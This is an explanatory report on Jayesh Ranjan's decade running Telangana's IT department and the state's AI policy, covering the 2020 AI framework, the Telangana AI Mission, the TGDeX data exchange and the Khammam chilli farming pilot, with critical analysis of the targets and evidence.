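# Jayesh Ranjan and AI Policy in the Indian State of Telangana

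## Who Jayesh Ranjan is and what an Indian state can decide about AI

Jayesh Ranjan is an officer of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the career civil service whose members run state and national departments under elected ministers. For about ten years, until April 2025, he headed the Information Technology, Electronics and Communications Department (the IT department) of Telangana, a state in southern India. Telangana separated from Andhra Pradesh in June 2014. It had about 35 million people at the 2011 census, and its capital, Hyderabad, is one of India's main software centres. Under Ranjan, the IT department published a framework for AI in 2020, set up a body to carry it out, and launched a wider AI strategy in 2024.

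### Career and posts

Ranjan joined the IAS in 1992 and came first in that year's national intake, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Jayesh Ranjan*. He has a master's degree in psychology from Delhi University, a business degree from the Indian Institute of Management in Calcutta and a master's in public management from the National University of Singapore. He spent more than 12 years in rural postings, working on tribal development, natural resources and poverty. He later ran tourism promotion, Hyderabad's urban development authority and the state's industrial promotion office.

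So he came to technology as an administrator and a promoter of investment. For much of his time at IT he was also in charge of industries, which meant that the official preparing the state's technology policy had the job of persuading technology companies to build there. An undated biography from ISB, the Indian School of Business, gives his duties as developing policy frameworks, attracting investment, finding uses for IT in government and promoting "digital empowerment" among citizens. Regulating technology is not on the list. When he left, Suares (2025), in *Ten years on, Telangana's investment poster boy, Jayesh Ranjan, transitions to CMO*, described him mainly through the investment deals he had brought in, from Davos to Japan. (Suares has him in the IT post since the state's formation and also leaving after ten years. June 2014 to April 2025 is closer to eleven, so the starting date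 is a little loose.)

Ranjan served under governments led by two rival parties. The Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), a regional party, governed Telangana until December 2023, and its IT minister was K. T. Rama Rao, the Chief Minister's son. The Congress party then won the state election, A. Revanth Reddy became Chief Minister and D. Sridhar Babu took over IT. Many senior officials lost their posts in the change, but Ranjan kept his for another sixteen months, despite what Suares called his closeness to Rama Rao. Ties to the BRS government could count against an official. When Reddy's government chose Sanjay Jaju as Chief Secretary, the state's top civil servant, in June 2026, one reason was that he had no association with the BRS government, as the news agency IANS reported in *Sanjay Jaju Appointed Telangana Chief Secretary* (2026).

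On 27 April 2025, the government moved Ranjan from IT to the Chief Minister's office to run its Industry and Investment Cell and a unit for speeding up investment approvals, with tourism, culture and archaeology as additional duties. Sanjay Kumar took over industries and IT, according to Telangana Today's *Major reshuffle of IAS officers in Telangana* (2025), and Suares also named Kumar at IT. Months later, The News Minute's *Jayesh Ranjan made head of HMDA metro area* named K. Ramakrishna Rao instead, but Rao had become Chief Secretary in the same reshuffle, and the two reports from the time are more likely to be right. By June 2026, Jaju held IT and industries as well as the Chief Secretary's job. The IT department's work since April 2025 is therefore that of Ranjan's successors, even where it carries out plans from his time.

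On 25 December 2025 the government moved him to urban development for the Hyderabad metropolitan area, according to Telangana Today (2025). A former colleague complained to The News Minute that losing him from the investment job just before the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos would hurt the state. His latest move, on 28 October 2026, was to the department of environment, forests, science and technology, where he holds the rank of Special Chief Secretary. He had confirmed the day before that he was seeking voluntary retirement, according to Prokerala's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Jayesh Ranjan Likely to Opt for Voluntary Retirement* (2026) reports that he would otherwise retire in September 2027.

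### What a department secretary does

In an Indian state, the minister has political charge of a department and answers for it in the legislature. The secretary, the senior official under the minister, drafts policy, advises the minister in writing, manages the staff and budget, and issues the orders that carry out decisions. The minister approves the policy, and larger questions go to the cabinet. "Principal Secretary" and "Special Chief Secretary" are ranks, and an officer of either rank can head a department. Ranjan was a Principal Secretary and then a Special Chief Secretary, but his job stayed much the same.

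A secretary who stays for ten years has a lot of influence, probably more than the formal description of the job suggests, because ministers depend on the drafts that reach them. But readers usually can't tell from a finished policy which ideas came from the secretary, the minister, a consultant or an industry body. A document from Ranjan's department is therefore better evidence of what the government adopted while he was in charge than of what he would have done alone.

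His public statements also need to be read with care. The 1968 conduct rules for the IAS forbid officers to publicly criticise any current or recent policy of the national or a state government. An officer who gives an interview about a state programme is normally presenting the government's case for it, and may have seen faults that the interview leaves out.

IAS officers take a real risk when they publicly go against the government. In the spring of 2025 Smita Sabharwal, the IAS officer then in charge of tourism in Telangana, reposted an image critical of the government over a land dispute at the University of Hyderabad. Police sent her a notice to give a statement. She lost the tourism post in the April reshuffle, and Ranjan took over her tourism and archaeology duties. Suares read the transfer as the government's indirect reply. This is an inference, since governments seldom give reasons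 for transfers, but other officers could draw it too.

Ranjan worked for two rival governments. If he made the same argument about AI under both Rama Rao and Sridhar Babu, he is less likely to have been repeating one minister's position. But this would be only weak evidence that the view was his own, since both governments wanted technology investment and would have welcomed the same speech.

### What states control and what they do not

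India's Constitution divides the subjects of lawmaking into three lists. States legislate on subjects such as policing and public order, agriculture, public health and hospitals, and land records. Parliament legislates on subjects such as telecommunications and banking, and on any subject not on the lists. Both can legislate on subjects in the third list, which includes criminal law and education, but national law normally prevails if the two conflict.

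Computing and AI are on none of the Constitution's lists, because the drafters finished in 1949. In practice, the general law of the digital economy is national. Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000 and a data protection law in 2023. A state still runs its own offices, keeps its own records and signs its own contracts.

In *Government with Algorithms*, a paper on AI in India's federal system, Abhivardhan and Singh (2025) conclude that states have no specific constitutional mandate over AI but can set up AI missions and schemes to promote the industry. They base this on the Sixth, Seventh and Eighth Schedules. The Sixth deals with tribal areas in the north-east and the Eighth with languages, so the argument depends almost entirely on the Seventh, which contains the three lists. They also found no significant court ruling on a conflict between the national government and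 a state over AI. They expect litigation to be about AI systems infringing property and fundamental rights, with few disputes over which level of government may regulate.

An Indian state is mainly a user and buyer of AI, with only a marginal role in regulating anyone else. Telangana's government can decide whether the police use facial recognition, whether a welfare office checks applicants with software, which farm and health datasets to publish, and what a supplier must prove before the state pays for an AI product. It needs no AI-specific approval from the national government for these decisions, though constitutional rights and national laws still apply. It cannot license AI models or write a general privacy code for companies.

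Abhivardhan and Singh draw a related distinction between AI as a subject of laws and policies and AI used in government operations. They use the term "fourth-party AI" for systems that perform public tasks with no formal policy justification, oversight or guidelines. A state has the most power over AI in its own operations, and therefore the most responsibility for it.

A state can set AI rules for itself. Tamil Nadu, another southern state, did so in 2020 with a policy on safe and ethical AI. The policy covers state bodies and joint ventures with the state, and it includes a scorecard for evaluating AI systems before officials release them for public use. Abhivardhan and Singh found no case in which anyone had applied the scorecard to a real system, and no sign that the monitoring committee had met. Their review of AI programmes in five states (Gujarat, Tamil Nadu, Maharashtra, Karnataka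 and Uttar Pradesh) found milder forms of the same weakness. The states had task forces and agreements, but their budgets were unclear and they had few measured results. This is a useful baseline for Telangana, because several states have published a policy, which is easier than carrying one out.

### The IndiaAI Mission and the national guidelines

The national government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which it launched in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees). The national IT ministry oversees the Mission, which funds computing power, datasets, training, start-ups and research on safe AI.

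The Mission mostly supplies computing power, data and models. By February 2026 it had brought more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which developers train and run AI models, into a subsidised national pool. Its data platform, AIKosh, held over 9,500 datasets and 273 models, according to an official explainer, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The platform had held 1,500 datasets the previous August. A state's universities and start-ups can apply for cheap computing that the state could not easily afford to buy, but the national government sets the terms.

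The rules came later and are much softer. The IT ministry released the national *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025, according to the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025). A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 public comments. The committee adopted seven principles, including fairness, accountability, "people first" and "innovation over restraint". The last means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.

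The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. It thought existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and crime, could deal with many of the risks if regulators enforced them promptly. It also recommended voluntary measures for companies, such as codes of practice, transparency reports, audits and complaint procedures. The argument for voluntary measures is that India's AI industry is young, that voluntary codes can change quickly, and that experience with them will show which ones should become binding. The committee left room for additional obligations where the risk is high, and for human oversight in sensitive sectors.

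Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad To Play Key Role As Test-Bed For India's 'Light-Touch' AI Rules* calls the approach "light-touch", while the committee described it as "balanced, agile, flexible, and pro-innovation". In a December 2025 release, the Press Information Bureau (2025) insisted that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI and that each sector's regulators remain responsible for enforcement. Because the voluntary part of the guidelines has no legal force, enforcement depends on the reach of those regulators.

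The *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not clearly cover state governments' own use of AI. The regulators on the committee's lists oversee banking, securities, insurance, telecoms, competition, medical research, universities and data protection. None of them has state police or welfare offices as its sector. The data protection law partly covers government bodies, but its rules were still pending when the committee wrote. The guidelines end with practical advice for industry and for regulators. A state department that uses AI on its own residents does not fit neatly into either group, although the industry advice is addressed to anyone who deploys AI.

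When the committee's recommendations mention states, they mostly treat them as adopters of AI. The committee wanted state governments, alongside national ministries and regulators, to spread the use of AI by building infrastructure and widening access to data and computing. It also recommended training officials in how to buy AI, after finding that they often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate a purchase or manage its risks. This training matters a good deal for states because purchasing is where they have the most control.

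States have no seat on the body that coordinates the national government's AI policy. The committee proposed a governance group of national ministries, regulators and advisers. The IT ministry set up a similar body on 13 April 2026, but without the sectoral regulators, as Nadkarni pointed out in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The members in that account are all national. The body's tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". A state might well want a say in that, because many of these uses would be in its own hospitals, farms and police stations.

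The national guidelines appeared about six months after Ranjan left the IT department, so his work there can't be judged by whether he followed them. During his decade there, India had no national AI rulebook, and any limits on the state's own use of AI beyond the general law had to come from the state itself. Telangana officials have since presented the guidelines as an opportunity. They told Deccan Chronicle that a planned AI innovation hub, with secure data facilities and high-performance computing, could be used to test transparency reports, algorithm audits and complaint procedures. Reddy has said that the state will use AI to find lost revenue in sales and excise taxes.

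## The 2020 AI framework, the Telangana AI Mission and Ranjan's case for state action

### The Year of AI

Telangana's AI programme began as a year-long schedule of hackathons and meetings. On 18 September 2019, Ranjan announced in Hyderabad that the state would celebrate 2020 as its AI year. Government agencies would set problems for companies and give them datasets to work on, according to Business Standard's *2020- "Year of AI" for Telangana* (2019). The state had also signed up to run pilot projects with NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, which had published a national AI strategy.

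Ranjan later told IndiaAI, the national government's AI portal, that "a few events wouldn't be enough" and that the department wanted to sustain the effort. Twelve partner organisations helped the department plan 74 events for the year.

The department kept the programme going during the pandemic, partly through online events such as the Xperience AI Virtual Summit. According to IndiaAI, Rama Rao, then the IT minister, presented the state's plans there. The department also set up a Covid data platform with more than 100 dashboards, which officials used to track the spread of the virus and to help with enforcement.

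The number of events held is unclear. Telangana Today's *TS excels in AI with actionable policy* (2021), a report on the government's own review of the year, gives a figure of over 120. Telangana Today's *AI adoption major focus for Telangana* (2021) reports that Ranjan spoke a few months later of more than 60 planned programmes. Both figures could be true if one programme held several events, or if many of the 120 were late additions. A count of events shows little beyond how busy the department was.

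### What the framework offered

In June 2020, the department published the Government of Telangana's AI policy, *Telangana's AI Framework*. It has a foreword by Rama Rao and Ranjan's name and contact details at the end, so it is a departmental document and not Ranjan's personal statement. Ranjan told IndiaAI that the department modelled it on NITI Aayog's "AI for all" and consulted many groups. Its stated vision was to make Telangana a global hub for AI and to "foster social innovation".

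The plan has six parts, which the department called pillars:

- a data exchange and shared high-performance computing
- skills and education
- governance, ethics and privacy
- research and innovation
- adoption of AI by government and business
- an investment fund for socially useful AI

The department chose five focus areas: health, farming, mobility, education and law enforcement. Law enforcement differs from the others because police use of AI can deprive people of their liberty, but the framework sets no special conditions for it.

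Much of the skills pillar dealt with routine data work. The department estimated that labelling, cleaning and preparing data took up more than 80% of the time in most AI projects. It planned to retrain workers from Telangana's large outsourcing industry as data labellers, which it hoped would bring jobs to smaller cities. The first two training centres were to be in Warangal and Karimnagar. The department also planned ten fellowships a year for researchers, with industry sharing the cost.

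The state offered companies a long list of incentives. It would consider refunding its entire share of sales tax for three years to start-ups with revenue under Rs 5 crore (50 million rupees). It would pay half the cost of filing a patent, up to Rs 5 lakh, and a quarter of the rent for multinationals opening AI centres, up to Rs 5 lakh a year. Up to ten start-ups a year could get a one-off grant of as much as Rs 10 lakh, or at most Rs 3 crore over the three years of the scheme. These are small sums for a state that wanted to be a global hub. The larger offers were probably subsidised land and a "tailor-made" package for very big projects, neither of which had a stated value.

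AI firms also automatically received the exemptions that Telangana already gave its IT companies. Under seven labour laws, including those on minimum wages, contract labour and maternity benefits, firms could certify their own compliance, and inspectors would visit only after a complaint. The laws still applied, but this arrangement depends on workers knowing their rights and daring to complain. That may be much harder for a newly trained data labeller in Karimnagar than for a software engineer with other job offers.

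### The GovTech Catalyst

The framework's most developed idea for getting AI into government was the GovTech Catalyst, a scheme in which the state would act as a start-up's first customer. It was to work like this:

1. A board from across the government picks a list of problems or public services.
2. Officials turn each problem into a competition, and suppliers bid to solve it.
3. The government funds a few of the suppliers for a fixed number of months. They research the problem, settle the scope of the project and build a minimum viable product, meaning the simplest version that does the job.
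4. If the results are promising, the government buys the product.

The department hoped to run about four of these programmes a year.

Suppose a city wants software that finds potholes. It gives three suppliers a small grant each and a few months. Officials test all three products on the same streets, then sign a full contract with the best supplier or with none of them. The city risks three small grants instead of one big contract, and it sees how the software works on its own roads before signing. The winner gets income and a government client to show to other buyers, which a young company usually lacks.

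This is a sensible design, but the department did not specify the details it needed to work: the amount of money, the number of months, who judges the results and what counts as promising. It also had not yet issued its guidelines for buying AI. There appears to be no published count of the rounds it ran.

In July 2024, Ranjan described a looser approach at the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi. Gupta (2024), in *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases*, reports that he promised Hyderabad's own start-ups a first work order "possibly without any process" and said, "There are no bids or competition."

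The state is still the first customer here, but it awards contracts directly, without competition. This can be justified because a small company can run out of money while it waits for a tender to finish. But officials no longer have rival products to compare, and direct awards make favouritism easier to practise and harder to spot. Ranjan was addressing an audience he wanted to attract, so he may have been exaggerating. He also said that the state had "a tested way of procuring", but Gupta does not explain how it was tested.

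### The Telangana AI Mission

The government set up the Telangana AI Mission (T-AIM) with NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, to carry out all six pillars of the framework, including ethics.

Its governing council first met on 2 July 2020. NASSCOM's account lists seven members: Ranjan, the president of NASSCOM, the heads of Nvidia in South Asia and Intel in India, the director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad, the head of the World Economic Forum's technology centre in India, and the chief executive of Wadhwani AI, which develops AI for farming and health. Ranjan held the state government's only seat, and Rama Devi Lanka, his department's director of emerging technologies, attended in his place. A NASSCOM manager presented the year's roadmap. The council chose farming and health as priorities, and members proposed collaborations on behalf of their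 organisations.

A state that wants AI expertise quickly will naturally turn to the people who have it. But Nvidia and Intel sell the chips for the kind of computing facility that the framework promised, and nobody on the council represented workers, patients or people on welfare, who were the most likely to object to a project. This is not evidence that anyone misused a seat.

T-AIM's main programme was Revv Up, an accelerator for AI start-ups that were past their earliest stage and were either in Hyderabad or planning to move there. It launched on 14 June 2021, and the first group was due to start in July. Start-ups got mentors, technical support, help with intellectual property and a chance to work on problems from government and industry. Ranjan said he was excited that NASSCOM would "execute the envisioned strategy" of T-AIM, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana AI Mission launches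 accelerator programme for AI startups* (2021).

By August 2023 Revv Up had supported over 142 start-ups, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana makes strides in realm of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ranjan put the number at over 150 in July 2024. Judging the accelerator would require knowing how many of these companies survived, raised money or sold anything to the state, but these figures only count participants.

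The 2023 number also comes from a study that T-AIM produced itself. The web page for NASSCOM's *State of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem in Telangana* says so openly and describes T-AIM as "supported by nasscom". So NASSCOM helped run the mission and then helped report on its progress. NASSCOM did the same in September 2024 with *Vision to Reality*, a volume of AI success stories with forewords by the Chief Minister, the IT minister, Ranjan, Lanka and a NASSCOM vice president. One of these, a farmland mapping project with Google, was still in development, and the section on its impact mostly describes benefits the project team expected. The facts in such reports may well be right, but an organisation that picks its own examples has little reason to include failures.

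### Targets and results

The framework had three promises that an outsider could check, and none of them has a clear published result.

The best-known claim was that AI would contribute $5 billion to the state's IT exports by 2025. In *Vision to Reality*, the IT minister, Sridhar Babu, put total IT exports at $32 billion and gave a new target of $200 billion by 2030, with AI as "a key driver", but he gave no figure for AI's share. Five billion would be about 16% of the $32 billion, which is possible but cannot be checked without a rule for what counts as an AI export. The framework has no such rule, so it is unclear whether ordinary billing software written with AI would count.

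The department also wanted at least 30,000 more AI workers by the end of 2022. There seems to be no published count against this target either. In 2024 Chief Minister Revanth Reddy wrote of an AI workforce of 3 lakh (300,000), ten times the targeted increase, but he gave neither a definition nor a starting figure. If he was using the department's definition, the state may have passed its target easily, but a broad enough definition would include much of Hyderabad's software industry. In the Government of Telangana's new strategy, *AI-Powered Telangana* (2024), the department promised to train 5 lakh (500,000) professionals by 2027.

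The last was the AI-Innovestment Fund, which was to raise money for start-ups working on "AI for social good". The framework gives no size or starting date for the fund, and there appears to be no public record of any investment by it. Ranjan, who has seldom described weaknesses in the state's programme publicly, has acknowledged a wider shortage of money. In Outlook Business' undated *Telangana IT Secretary Interview*, he attributed the lack of late-stage funding partly to the small number of venture capital firms in Hyderabad and called for a study of what had worked elsewhere.

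The state made more progress on its computing promise. In May 2021 Ranjan reported two high-performance computing facilities, one at IIT Hyderabad and the other at Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University (JNTU), which was to let outside researchers use its machines.

### Ranjan's argument

Ranjan's talks from 2019 to 2024 are consistent enough to piece together a theory of AI policy, though he has never set one out at length in public. He thinks a state should supply what private companies can't easily get for themselves and then buy what they make.

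Most of Ranjan's accounts of the state's role start with data. In 2019 he was offering companies government datasets, and in November 2020 he presented the state's open data policy as one of the first two in India, according to Telangana Today's *TS govt to use AI for agricultural innovation* (2020). He then turns to computing power for start-ups that can't afford their own. He was unusually strict about skills. While he was acting head of JNTU, the university made a basic AI course compulsory for students of every subject. He told the 2024 summit that "it was not just a formality", since students had to attend and pass exams.

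He also wants the state to bring companies, universities and departments together, which was the purpose of the Year of AI and T-AIM, and to give start-ups their first contract. In his 2021 summary of the framework, he also included standards for the ethical use of data, but he listed them last and said little about what they should contain.

Ranjan's evidence that this works is mostly the number of AI use cases. By July 2024, he said, the state had rolled out 52 in four years while other governments were "still developing familiarity with AI". Gupta adds that 14 public departments were using AI. The total would be impressive if all 52 were in regular use, but it may include pilots, since one of Ranjan's examples, image recognition to catch poachers, was on trial in a couple of wildlife reserves. *Vision to Reality*, published two months later, has entries for only six government projects.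 It is a selection, but a public list of all 52, with the purpose and results of each, would have shown what the total included.

Another of his examples is Mitra, a screening application for drug addiction. A worried parent or teacher fills in a 39-point survey about a young person, and an algorithm estimates how likely the young person is to become a full-blown addict and suggests what to do. Ranjan called the first results "very encouraging", but the article has no accuracy figures.

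In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young people, 50 will become addicts, and the software is right 90% of the time about both those who will and those who won't. It correctly flags 45 of the 50, but also flags 95 of the 950 who would have been fine. About two thirds of its flags are therefore false alarms, despite the 90% accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a young person is flagged. A quiet talk with a counsellor does little harm, while a note in a school file might do a lot. Counting use cases means counting Mitra and a pothole detector as the same kind of success.

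Ranjan also remarked in 2024 that the new IndiaAI Mission was close to Telangana's framework. The two do overlap, judging by the list of the national mission's pillars from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international group that India chaired at the time. The clearest pillar missing from Telangana's 2020 plan is foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. But the overlap is weak evidence that the national government learned from Telangana, because by Ranjan's own account his department had followed an earlier national document, so the two plans share a source.

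### Adoption before rules

In practice, Telangana adopted AI first and left most of the rules for later. When the framework came out, the ethics committee and purchasing guidelines were still only planned, while the department was already arranging pilots.

A decent argument for doing it this way is that officials who have never bought or used an AI system are unlikely to write good rules for one, and that a pilot can reveal problems nobody anticipated. India's national guidelines later took a similar approach. According to Deccan Chronicle, they prioritize cases of actual harm and try to avoid heavy compliance burdens.

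This works well for potholes but much less well for policing or welfare, where the first person to discover the problem may be someone the police have wrongly stopped or an office has refused food rations. By then the department also has a contract, trained staff and a public success to defend. The sensible version of Ranjan's approach would let low-risk uses go ahead quickly and require written rules before the risky ones. The framework makes no such distinction among its five focus areas.

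Writing the rules first does not guarantee protection either, because an official must also have the job of applying them and the power to say no. A Government of India page on state programmes cites Tamil Nadu for its AI safeguards and Telangana for its datasets and computing, but Abhivardhan and Singh found no case of Tamil Nadu's scorecard in use.

In Telangana, that official would have worked for Ranjan. His department recruited AI companies, subsidised them, bought from them and was supposed to oversee the ethics of what they sold. For much of the time, he also ran the industries department. The argument for keeping these roles in one office is that a state has few people who understand AI, and spreading those people across departments could leave the overseers knowing less than the people they oversee. A single department is also easier to hold responsible.

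The problem is that officials' incentives favour adopting AI over rejecting unsafe systems. Ranjan's statement on the Government of Telangana's *Special Chief Secretary* page describes Telangana as the national "pioneer" in adopting technology. When he presented the 2024 strategy, he said the goal was to provide AI services to more than one crore (10 million) people by 2027, according to The Hindu's *Strategy document to transform Telangana into an AI-powered State unveiled*. On measures like these, rejecting a system as unsafe only reduces the number of use cases. Ranjan may well have turned down bad products, but none of these talks and interviews mentions one.

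In its 2024 strategy, the department proposed an advisory council with members from government, industry and academia to work with the Chief Minister's office. The council would guide research, skills and the planned AI City as well as "ethical & responsible adoption", and the Emerging Technologies Wing of Ranjan's department would carry out its advice. This would add a layer above the department, but both levels would still combine promotion with oversight. An independent reviewer with the power to stop a purchase would have been a bigger change.

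### Jobs, regulation and risk

Ranjan has said very little on record about the harm AI might do. On 30 December 2020 he spoke at an ISB (2020) event called "Intelligent Automation and Future of Work", where job losses would seem a hard topic to avoid. According to the school's summary, he declared "the decade of AI" and described better government and better lives. The rest of the summary covers shorter queues for doctors, higher farm yields and less traffic, and doesn't mention anyone losing work. The summary is short and the school may have left things out, but his two forewords from September 2024 are complete, and they don't mention job losses or risks either. Neither does the Outlook Business interview, but its questions were all about start-ups.

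The conduct rules for civil servants explain some of this, since an officer can't publicly attack government policy, but they can't be the whole explanation. In his foreword to *Vision to Reality*, Sridhar Babu acknowledges concerns about job displacement and proposes training in response. Ranjan's own foreword is on the next page, and he could have repeated his minister's point there without risk.

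The state's politicians have since become much more outspoken. In February 2026 Reddy asked the national government for an AI ministry that would draft laws against misuse, according to Fullhyderabad's *Revanth Reddy Urges Centre To Create AI Ministry* (2026). The next month he called AI a "double-edged sword" and said the state was considering a tax on AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, The News Minute reported. In August Sridhar Babu warned that workers without new skills could lose their jobs, although he expected overall employment to grow, according to *Telangana Upskills Workforce for AI Era* (2026).

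Ranjan had left the IT department by then, and no comparable statement from him is known from 2025 or 2026, though panel talks and trade interviews from those years may contain one. In his known public statements, he explains in detail how a state can get more AI but says almost nothing about when it should refuse it.

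## Opening government data, AI in farming and the 2024 plan for an AI City

### Open data since 2016

Ranjan usually began with data when he explained what a state could do for AI companies. Telangana's Open Data Policy dates from 2016, four years before its AI policy. It requires departments to share government data with the public and provides for a state portal. The expected benefits included less duplicate data collection, a known owner for each main dataset and better information for officials, according to the Government of Telangana's *Institutional Support by Telangana Govt Departments* (2021).

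Another expected benefit was "greater integration of individual databases", which is a different aim from openness. Anyone can use the bus routes a department publishes, but when officials link records about the same household, as they do with the Samagra Vedika system, only the officials learn more about residents.

In June 2020 the portal had 192 datasets, including some for Hyderabad's metro and suburban trains. In its AI framework that month, the Government of Telangana planned to build a data exchange in stages. It would first create core government datasets and certify data providers, then open a platform where companies and researchers could upload their own data. Companies with a presence in Telangana would pay a small fee per use, and those that contributed data would get free access for a limited period. The state aimed to have public datasets for all the framework's focus areas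 within two years.

This was partly an investment offer. Open data normally means data that anyone may reuse, wherever they are. The reward for contributors was also weak. A hospital chain might spend a lot on cleaning and anonymising its scans, which its rivals could then use, and a period of free access to something already cheap probably wouldn't persuade it to share them. The certificates were meant to show that data was safe, ethical and of high quality, in line with a national privacy law that Parliament did not pass until 2023.

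In its 2024 strategy, the Government of Telangana added a three-level scale for judging departments' data. Level 1 is data that is neither digital nor in a standard format. Level 2 is standard digital data in aggregate form, such as the number of diabetic patients in each district. Level 3 is digital data about individuals that complies with the privacy law, such as one row per patient. Individual records can be more useful than district totals for training a model. But the scale gives departments a higher grade for producing more detailed personal data, even though district totals would be sufficient and safer for many public uses.

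### The Telangana Data Exchange

Under Ranjan, the department also used the 2024 strategy to announce the Telangana Data Exchange (TGDeX), a shared platform for government agencies, researchers and companies. Sridhar Babu launched it on 2 July 2025, about nine weeks after Ranjan's transfer.

The Emerging Technologies Wing developed TGDeX with support from Japan's aid agency, Boston Consulting Group and the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, according to the Italian Trade Agency's *Telangana Unveils First State-Led Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2025). So the plan dates from Ranjan's time, but his successors launched the platform and have run it since. No public record seems to show how much of the software existed by April 2025, but the partners are unlikely to have built it from nothing in nine weeks.

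A start-up might want to predict which pregnant women are likely to miss check-ups. According to TGDeX's user guide *Data Banks*, the start-up's developers can search for health datasets and filter them by publisher, file type and date. Each dataset's page shows its owner and licence, the years and area it covers, and a preview of the first few rows. Each dataset also has a readiness score, a percentage that rates how complete, clean and well documented the data is.

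The score is useful but doesn't measure whether the data is representative. A set of clinic records could score 95% yet omit every woman who never went to a clinic, and the start-up may need to find those women most.

The publisher chooses the terms of access. Any registered user can download an open dataset immediately. Developers who want a restricted dataset write a brief justification and wait for the publisher's approval. A private dataset is visible only to the person who uploaded it.

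The developers can then work in the sandbox, an online workspace where they write and run code on the platform's data using common open-source tools. They can also download trained models or test them on the platform, as TGDeX's *AI Models* explains. They have to apply to use graphics processors. According to TGDeX's *Sandbox IDE*, applicants describe the project, name the TGDeX dataset they are using and estimate how many hours of computing they need. The criteria are the project's impact, its technical need and its fit with the state's AI mission. Successful applicants get a quota with an expiry date. When the quota runs out, the system saves the work and suspends the session.

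The application form has optional questions about past projects, venture capital support and the company's valuation, and answering them strengthens a request. T. Ravikiran, the state's commissioner for electronic services, has written that TGDeX makes "ideas, not capital" the main driver of innovation. Asking about investors and valuation could instead favour start-ups that can already afford computing.

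The 2020 plan's fee per use has apparently gone, since Ravikiran describes the government's datasets as free to anyone. A weaker check seems to have replaced the plan's certification of data providers. An "organisation manager" must approve each dataset before it goes on the platform, but TGDeX's *Overview* gives start-up founders and department heads as examples of such managers, so a founder could apparently approve the company's own data.

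TGDeX can take data from companies, universities and charities. At the launch, officials said that private and academic data would arrive "soon", according to Angel One's *Telangana Launches TGDeX India’s First AI Data Infrastructure* (2025). Writing after the platform's first developer competition had finished, Ravikiran still expected non-government data to come "over time". Companies have much the same reasons to keep their data to themselves as they had in 2020.

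The latest public figures appear to be from the launch. Angel One reported over 500 datasets from government departments, while NewsMeter's *What is TGDeX?* put the total at over 480. By either count, the state had added roughly 300 datasets in five years. AIKosh, the national platform, had about three times as many a month later. These counts are a rough guide, since a dataset may be anything from a short table to ten years of satellite images.

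The number of users is even less clear. NewsMeter described TGDeX as "integrated with more than 3,000 AI startups", which could mean that the startups actively use it or only that they are on a mailing list. Angel One's figure of 420 proposals from 240 start-ups is more informative, because a proposal takes some effort. The first competition led to six use cases, according to Ravikiran, and officials were choosing among 30 to 35 more ideas for the next one.

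The South First's *Telangana's lessons for India's AI journey*, a 2026 commentary, counts TGDeX among the state's successes because it lowers barriers for start-ups. This is plausible, but showing it would require examples of products that developers could not have made without the platform. In the 2024 strategy, the department promised public dashboards on how developers used the data, which would help to test the claim.

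### The chilli farmers of Khammam

The department planned TGDeX as an extension of an earlier farm data exchange, and farming is also where the state's partners have reported measured results. According to Telangana Today, the state worked with the World Economic Forum on a farming programme with four parts: better services for farmers from planting to sale, a sandbox for testing farm technology, the data exchange, and a framework for managing the data.

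The services part began with Saagu Baagu, a pilot with chilli farmers in Khammam district. Telangana Today dates the pilot to 2022 and Deccan Chronicle to 2021. The non-profit Digital Green ran it with support from the Gates Foundation, and it reached more than 7,000 farmers, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023). Farmers got AI-generated advice, soil tests, chilli quality tests and access to online selling.

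Deccan Chronicle's *NITI Aayog Lauds Telangana’s AI Booster for Agriculture* reports that farmers used 5% less fertiliser, got 11% higher prices because of better quality and earned about Rs 66,000 more per acre in each crop cycle, "effectively doubling" their earnings. The World Economic Forum puts the price gain at 8% and also reports a 21% rise in yield and a 9% fall in pesticide use.

The doubling is possible if "earnings" means profit. A 21% rise in yield and an 8% rise in price together increase sales by about 31%. For example, a farmer who sells chillies worth Rs 2.15 lakh per acre and spends Rs 1.5 lakh growing them would make a profit of Rs 65,000. With 31% more sales and the same costs, the profit would be about Rs 1.31 lakh, or twice as much. A farmer with lower costs would also gain, but the profit would not double.

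It is less clear that the pilot caused the gains. The headline figures come without an explanation of how the project team measured them or whether it compared these farmers with similar ones outside the pilot. A comparison matters a lot for chillies because yields depend on weather and pests, and prices depend on how much everyone else grows. If participants' yields rose by 21% in a good year and their neighbours' rose by 15%, the pilot could account for only about six percentage points of the increase. That difference might also partly reflect who signed up, since keener farmers may be more likely to join.

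NITI Aayog called the results "promising and replicable" after a single cropping season. "Promising" seems fair, but showing that the results can be replicated would take at least a second season, preferably one with bad weather or low prices.

Even a comparison group would not show how much the AI contributed. Without any AI, a soil test can show a farmer that the field needs less fertiliser, and a quality test can help the farmer bargain for a better price. A government deciding whether to spend on AI or on soil laboratories has reason to care which part of the package worked.

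In October 2023 the state expanded the programme, with a target of five lakh (500,000) farmers across ten districts and five crops. The target is about 70 times the size of the pilot, and it is unclear how many farmers the programme has reached. The state could have used the expansion to get better evidence cheaply, by picking five of the ten districts by lot to start first and comparing them with the other five for a season.

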